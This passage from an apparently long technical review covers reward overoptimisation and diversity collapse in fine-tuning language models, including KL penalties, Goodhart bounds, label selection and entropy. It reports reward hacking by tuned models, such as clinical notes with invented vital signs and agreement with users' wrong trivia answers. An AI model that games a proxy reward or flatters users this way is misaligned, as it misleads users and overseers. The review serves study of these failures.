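The cause may differ from that in ordinary reinforcement learning. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, and two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is lowest whenever those two are equally likely, even if the model almost always produces the third, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

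Image models have the same problem. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned an image model on CLIP score alone and tracked its scores on two models of human preference, HPS and HP. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4% and the other two had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP gained only 0.7 percentage points and HP lost 3.4. HPS and HP are also proxies, but they predict human choices more accurately than CLIP does (73% and 88%, against 60%).

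### Matching strength to the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that proxies improved when trained on more comparisons, but they found no clean formula relating the two. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, whereas using 8,000 different ones did.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a formula. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

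√(min(log M, K))

Their model assumes that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. They prove that

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound has two parts. The KL budget limits the gain to σ√(2K), the same square-root bound that Mroueh derived. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about any other response. The best of m normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above average. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain comes within a constant factor of the bound.

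They conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, log(pM) is 6.9 nats. Ten times as much data raises it to 9.2 nats but raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 15%. If the proxy's rewards are normally distributed, the corresponding β falls from 0.27 to 0.23 of their standard deviation. Even a large increase in data justifies only a slightly stronger reward. The rule is more useful for adjusting an existing budget than for choosing the first one, because p is idealised and would be hard for a developer to measure.

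True reward falls because real proxies have errors, and the theory doesn't explain this decline. The proxy in the proof is ideal: it gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. The gain levels off once K is too large.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses. They then found the highest true reward each proxy could reach with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192.

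For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80%, and M itself 57%. The first two are hard to tell apart because, over this range of M, one is almost a straight-line function of the other. For the two larger proxies, the square root of log M did significantly better than log M. With random errors in a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better.

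Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with exponential tilting, weighting all 8,192 responses by exp(r/β) instead of picking one, for many values of β. The square root of log M fitted the peaks about as well as before (99.1%, 98.9% and 97.0% for the three proxies). The reported fits are for the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the rule for setting K still rests mainly on the theory. They leave tests with human preferences and with trained models to future work.

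### When the KL penalty cannot help

These rules all assume that less drift means less damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption fails if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. A model can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet no more true reward than it started with.

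Suppose that an error above t in the proxy reward has probability 1/t³ under the reference model. A tuned model could produce errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. If the tuned model instead produces errors above one million in 0.001% of its outputs, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the same change produces a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

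The tilted distribution doesn't exist in the heavy-tailed case, because its normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β. Real models write texts of limited length, so their rewards have a maximum, but that maximum may be too high to matter in practice.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences to which one of the models gave too high a reward. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was very unlikely. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

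Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β can raise the true reward indefinitely if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to a lack of independence, since outputs that exploit the proxy may also tend to be bad. Light-tailed errors are therefore not enough to make a strong reward safe.

One remedy is to bound the reward. This can create a new error if extreme outcomes really matter, as they do for a trading system's profits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is

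log(average of p/p_ref over outputs drawn from p)

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, so a huge ratio on a rare output adds little to it. In the example with errors above one million, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats but the Rényi divergence is 18.4. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, proxy and true reward stayed closer together with the Rényi divergence than with KL.

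### Using true labels to set the strength

A developer who can obtain some true rewards can use them to estimate the reward strength at which true reward peaks. Wang and colleagues use about 200 labelled examples to calibrate SLOP, their version of the tilted distribution with an extra power α on the reference probabilities. The method generates candidate answers to the labelled questions, calculates how often each setting would select a correct one, and adjusts α and the reward strength by gradient ascent. The reward strength can become negative, in case the proxy is more often wrong than right.

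Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could vary. The reference model alone was right 63% of the time, or 66% if it always gave its most likely answer. Calibration put nearly all the weight on the reward when the proxy was accurate and relied on the reference model when the proxy was poor. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, calibration made the reward strength negative, so the proxy's choice of an answer counted as evidence against that answer. The combination of reference model and proxy was generally at least as accurate as the better of the two alone.

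The method can also combine several language models, using each one's average log-probability per token as a score. The table gives accuracy on school maths problems. One model generated up to 200 answers, and all four models scored them.

| Model writing the answers | Ordinary sampling | Strongest best-of-n baseline | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
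| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Best-of-n also achieves most of the improvement over ordinary sampling. Calibration adds at most three percentage points for the weaker models and nothing for the strongest. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the 200 labels are easy to obtain. For essays or medical notes, an expert would have to provide each label.

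### Correcting the proxy where it is most likely to fail

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the model can follow a bad proxy but does not improve the proxy. Expert labels can improve the proxy, but labelling typical outputs may miss the mistakes that matter. If the reference model rarely produces the outputs that the proxy overrates, few of them will appear in a random sample of its outputs, even though strong optimisation will make them common.

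Envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) introduce in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, chooses outputs for labelling with this in mind. It considers every correction to the proxy that is small enough to be plausible. For each output, it finds the highest probability that tuning on any of those corrected rewards would give it, and samples in proportion to that probability. If an output has probability q after tuning on the current proxy, its sampling weight is

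q / [q + (1 − q)·exp(−c/β)]

where c is the largest plausible correction for that output. With c/β = 2 and only two possible outputs, one that the tuned model produces 3% of the time receives 16% of the labels. In practice, a developer can draw outputs from the model tuned on the uncorrected proxy and keep the less likely ones more often.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on writing clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The proxy was a language model that scored how complete a note was, so it favoured notes with invented blood pressures and other vital signs. A stronger model labelled eight notes in place of physicians. These notes came either from the original model or from the envelope distribution. Another model then used the labels to rewrite the proxy's instructions.

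| | Original model | Tuned, typical notes labelled | Tuned, envelope notes labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the stronger model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented nearly all the harm, but the tuned model was hardly better than the original. It did write more complete notes, which the proxy rewarded.

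In the second test, a user states a wrong answer to a trivia question and the proxy rewards agreement. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting toward the uncorrected proxy at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on typical answers it was still above 33%, whereas 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. This test exaggerates the practical benefit, because there were only 116 possible answers and an expert could have labelled them all. But it isolates the effect of choosing what to label, since everything else was the same.

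Dandapanthula and colleagues also bound how far the result falls short of tuning on the true reward. The bound is proportional to 1/β, the proxy's remaining error on the sampled outputs, and how badly those samples cover what tuning might produce. A stronger reward therefore requires a more accurate proxy. The guarantee assumes that the proxy is already fairly close to the true reward, which a developer usually can't verify.

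### A perfect reward can still cause collapse

Better labels reduce overoptimisation, but they don't prevent a loss of diversity. In the four-poem example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the ballad's share from 30% to 91% even if the rewards are exactly right, which makes overoptimisation impossible. Wang and colleagues face the same problem when they calibrate on true rewards, because the best weights may be infinite, which makes the output deterministic. They can avoid this by penalising large weights.

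A model can also exploit a proxy while its outputs stay diverse, and measuring diversity would not reveal this. For example, a model that exploits a heavy-tailed proxy in 0.001% of its outputs keeps almost all its variety, and a model could write very different clinical notes that all contain an invented blood pressure.

A developer therefore has to find two limits: the strength at which true reward starts to fall, and the strength at which the loss of variety is no longer worth the gain. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. measured reward but not diversity, so their curves show only the first limit. More preference data raises that limit but does not change the second. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons and raises the KL budget from 6.9 to 9.2 nats may get a model that gives better answers but repeats itself more.

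## Does the coefficient or the length of training decide the loss of diversity?

Most arguments about β concern the optimum, but Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence, so a model tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty. The number of training steps may therefore affect diversity more than the coefficient does.

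### Training time as reward strength

A simplified model shows how the two are related. Suppose that every possible output has its own logit, that training uses exact averages, and that there is no KL penalty. Natural policy gradient is a form of policy gradient that measures each step by how much it changes the output distribution. As Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, note, it changes each logit in proportion to the advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward. The average is the same for every output and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so a step of size s gives

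p_next(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s·r(x))

Starting from the reference model, t steps multiply together:

p_t(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(s·t·r(x))

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(s·t). With s = 0.01, the four-poem model writes the ballad 30% of the time after 100 steps, as it would at β = 1. After 400 steps it writes the ballad 91% of the time, as it would at β = 0.25.

With a KL penalty, each step also shrinks the log ratio log(p/p_ref) by a fraction s·β. Adding up many small steps gives

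reward strength after t steps = (1 − exp(−β·s·t)) / β

| β | s·t = 1 | s·t = 10 | s·t = 100 | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 10 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

When β·s·t is far below 1, as in the upper left of the table, training time sets the strength and β hardly matters. When it is far above 1, the model has reached its optimum and further training changes nothing. A run is halfway to its final strength when β·s·t is 0.69.

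Every entry in the table is a tilt of the same reference model, so two runs with the same average reward have the same distribution and the same diversity, even if one was short and unpenalised and the other long and penalised. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affected true reward in the way early stopping does.

### Where large networks depart from the simple case

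Under ordinary policy gradient, which Sinha and colleagues analyse, the more common of two equally good answers gains probability faster. Without a penalty to counteract this, the odds between them widen with every step. Natural policy gradient would keep the odds constant however long training lasted.

Training also uses only a few samples per prompt. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight, and whenever it is missing, it loses probability to the correct answers that do appear. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective step size as well.

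The simplified model's least realistic assumption is probably that each output has its own logit. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to solve one problem changes its answers to others. Pass@k can therefore fall even on problems not used in training, whereas in the simplified model it cannot fall on any problem with a verifiable reward.

### Why many recipes drop the penalty

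According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is meant to prevent overoptimisation, drift into unnatural language, and forgetting. Overoptimisation is less of a worry when a program checks the answers, and Cui and colleagues chose maths and coding tasks partly to avoid it. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used training recipe, gives a further reason to drop the penalty on distance: a model has to move far from where it started to learn long chains of reasoning.

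Cui and colleagues set β to zero by default, as did the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, when they trained on verifiable rewards. The accuracy results mostly support this choice. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with β between 0.05 and 1, lower values gave higher accuracy in both set-ups that trained stably.

A small penalty did help in asynchronous training, where the model learns from samples from slightly older versions of itself. Runs with β = 0.005 stayed stable in cases where runs without a penalty did not. But Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not diversity. Dropping the penalty reduced coverage in Kruszewski and colleagues' proof-writing runs, so the best recipe for accuracy may still be a poor choice for diversity.

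### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tracked the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. In runs of 2,400 steps without a penalty, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. Throughout training, accuracy R and entropy H followed

R = −a·exp(H) + b

with a and b fitted separately for each model and type of task. At zero entropy the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. Lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 nats per token adds 1.07a to accuracy, and using up the last 0.5 nats adds 0.65a.

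They explain the fall in entropy by showing that a small update changes it by approximately minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its logit. Reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. The covariance stayed mostly positive, so training mainly strengthened what the models already tended to write.

Some loss of entropy is unavoidable. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the highest possible entropy falls as the average reward rises, once that reward exceeds what uniformly random choice would earn. This need not cost any good answers. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of complete responses into

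entropy of right versus wrong + P(right) · entropy among right answers + P(wrong) · entropy among wrong answers

Suppose a model is right half of the time, with four equally likely correct proofs and 100 equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 3.69 nats, of which 0.69 comes from whether the proof is correct, 0.69 from which correct proof it gives, and 2.30 from which wrong one. If training removes every wrong proof and keeps the four correct ones equally likely, entropy falls to 1.39 nats and no correct proof becomes rarer. If the model then comes to give the same correct proof every time, entropy falls to zero, and only this second fall is a loss of useful variety.

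Yu and colleagues also tested whether entropy predicts accuracy when the training method changes, and found that it did not. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six methods. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within a quarter of the run, yet the two models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of 500 maths problems. Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to keep entropy up, had the highest average accuracy over five tests on the smaller model but one of the lowest final entropies. On the larger model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

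Cui and colleagues' curve therefore describes how an unpenalised run proceeds, and a given gain in accuracy does not always require the same loss of entropy. Entropy is also distinct from variety among correct answers, which Yu and colleagues examined by sorting valid solutions by strategy. Every trained model they could assess had lost some of this variety. They ran each method only once per model size, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

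### The case that models train for too long

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to updates that continue after they are no longer useful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with β = 0. The table shows averages across two harder tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

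| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, single-attempt accuracy rose by 0.4 points while coverage fell by 4.6 points. Success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, so the training curve did not show the drop in coverage.

Their explanation depends on how quickly pass@k levels off. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so at p = 1/8, pass@256 is already practically 100%. Once one of the eight answers sampled for a problem is correct, further training on that problem can therefore barely raise pass@256, but it still makes the sampled correct answers more likely. By the end of training, problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight made up 64% of the updates, up from 16%.

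A problem with one correct answer in eight may have a p well below 1/8. A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in 8% of groups, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves a little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a Bayesian estimate, which still assigns 97% of the potential gain to problems with no correct answer among the eight.

They tested the idea by training only on problems with a given number of successes. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder tests, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Even standard training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

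Stopping early recovered much of the loss. The next table gives results for W-RF and BBG. W-RF gives less weight to correct answers than to wrong ones. BBG, Chen and colleagues' method, adds their Bayesian estimate to W-RF and skips problems on which the model has little left to gain. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in percent.

| Model | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.5, 78.5 | 24.4, 80.9 |
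| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5, 73.7 | 38.9, 77.9 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 36.3, 77.4 | 36.0, 79.4 |
| BBG, same number of steps as 20 epochs | 37.1, 78.5 | 37.1, 81.1 |

Early stopping lowered pass@1 by two or three points here, so it is a trade-off. BBG, in the last row, took as many optimisation steps as the 20-epoch run but kept the original model's coverage, which suggests that the choice of problems matters more than the number of steps. β was zero throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would also have preserved coverage. In the simplified model it would, because the strength stops growing once it reaches 1/β.

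### The stage at which diversity disappears

Reinforcement learning may not cause most of the loss of diversity. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models tuned with human feedback gave less varied answers than models with supervised tuning alone, which learn to imitate example answers. Raising the coefficient β lowered the reward, as expected, but it also lowered the diversity of answers to the same prompt.

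Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between answers, ignoring any reasoning before the answer. Olmo 3's Think models learn to reason at length before answering, its Instruct models answer directly, and its RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

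| Model | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised tuning, which has neither a reward nor a β, caused the largest loss of diversity in both full sequences. Karouzos and colleagues link the size of the loss to the training data. The Think models imitated reasoning from only two other models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is confounded because Instruct started from the Think model after that model's supervised tuning, and recovered part of the diversity it had lost.

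The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence for training without a penalty, because these models had learned much less than Think. They answered 50–61% of school maths problems correctly on the first attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%, while Think reached 93%. A model that has barely changed will keep its diversity. There was also no version trained with a penalty, so the result can't support Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that removing the penalty helps preserve diversity.

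Some of the lost diversity is not worth keeping, because it consisted of wrong answers. When they compared only correct outputs on tasks with checkable answers, 83% of the fall in diversity remained for following formatting instructions and 57–64% for maths, but less than 10% remained on one of the two programming tests, where training had mostly removed wrong programs.

### Self-distillation and compounding losses

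In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a correct solution in its prompt, and the student, which doesn't, learns to match the teacher's probability for each token. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that with a fixed teacher the optimum is

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(i(x)/(1 + β))

where i(x) is the average change in the log-probability of response x when the teacher sees a correct solution. Reward has dropped out of the formula, so two equally correct answers no longer keep their original odds.

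Suppose that one correct answer is three times as likely as another, and that most of the solutions shown resemble the common one. Seeing them might, on average, double the odds in favor of the common answer. The odds would then be six to one at β = 0 and 4.2 to one at β = 1. This change is modest, but it can compound, because in practice the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student and the solutions often come from the student too. If the odds doubled in each of ten successive rounds without a penalty (β = 0), they would pass 3,000 to one.

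Their simulation shows how strong this feedback can be. It has 100 possible actions, with two separate groups that earn the same reward. GRPO kept both groups at every β above zero, while self-distillation collapsed onto one of them at every β they tried.

On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B had a pass@1 of 72.7% and a pass@16 of 78.7% with self-distillation, compared with 71.9% and 83.6% with GRPO. With Olmo 3, the gap in pass@16 was wider, at 75.5% against 84.0%, although self-distillation's pass@1 was seven points higher. In a separate task, finding paths through a graph, the student models lost diversity even when the example solutions came from a more diverse model.

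### When β does not do what its value suggests

The effect of β also depends on how a training program estimates the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. Shah and colleagues compare two common estimates, called K1 and K3:

K1 = log(p/p_ref)

K3 = p_ref/p − 1 − log(p_ref/p)

Suppose the tuned model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both estimators average 0.14 nats, the true divergence, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

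Training, however, depends on the gradient, which depends on where the program puts the estimate. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

- K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average.
- K1 in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so β adds noise and no penalty at all.
- K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, acts like a forward KL penalty on each token.
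- K3 in the reward gives a wrong gradient, and training with it collapsed partly or completely at every β tested.

The difference between the first and third options grows as a model collapses. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and tuning has raised the probability of one from 0.25 in the reference to 0.99. The correct gradient pulls that token's logit back with a force of 0.056β, while K3 in the loss pulls with an average force of 0.74β, about 13 times as much. Nearly all of the K3 force comes from the 1% of samples that contain the other token, so a small batch would often have almost none of it.

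Many runs with K1 in the loss became unstable, and those that stayed stable performed much like runs with no penalty, as the calculation predicts. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on maths and 19% on science questions. If a study finds no effect of β on diversity, its penalty may therefore not have been working.

### Varying the coefficient and the training length together

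In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) come closest to separating the two explanations. They trained Llama-3.1 to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual choice versus obligations to a group. They used eight reward strengths from 5 to 1,000 and tested each model at several points during training.

The model's default view depended on reward strength. On new multiple-choice questions, it chose the favoured side 52% of the time at a strength of 5, 69% at 20 and 92% at 1,000. Its written answers shifted in the same direction.

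The model's ability to argue for a requested side in its own words changed differently. On a scale where 7 means full compliance and 4 is neutral, the original model scored 6.28. After 48 updates, every version still scored about 6. By the end of training, scores had fallen to between 4.3 and 5.5. The weakest rewards did not prevent the drop, as the score was 4.31 at a strength of 10 and 5.38 at 1,000. In multiple-choice tests, though, the ability to follow either side declined faster when the reward was stronger.

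The design of the penalty may explain part of this. It compared only the relative probabilities of the two answer options, so it did not limit changes to anything else the model might write. At a strength of 10, the trained models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of 13%, down from more than 90%. Longer training could therefore do damage that β could not prevent. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once and did not compare models with the same reward.

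Passaro and colleagues compared image models trained with different values of β at matched reward. On the text task, a larger β kept clearly more diversity. The simplified model predicts no difference, so β seems to do more on that task than set how far training goes. But the comparison uses only the first checkpoint to reach each score, so it doesn't show what happens when training continues.

A decisive experiment would combine the two designs by training the same starting model at several values of β, including zero, and continuing each run well after its reward had levelled off. Saving checkpoints would let one run cover many training lengths with little extra computation, provided that the learning rate stays constant. Otherwise a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to the end of a short one. The penalty should use K1 in the reward, and the rewards should not be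 divided by their standard deviation, so that β means the same thing in every run. Each setting needs several random seeds.

The researchers would then plot diversity among correct answers, and pass@k on new problems, against reward. If all the checkpoints fell on one curve, β and training length would be two ways of setting the same reward strength, and developers could use whichever took less compute. If late checkpoints had less diversity than early ones with the same reward, long training would be reducing diversity separately from its effect on reward. If runs with a larger β kept more diversity at the same reward and the same number of steps, the penalty would be worth the loss of accuracy even for developers who stop early.
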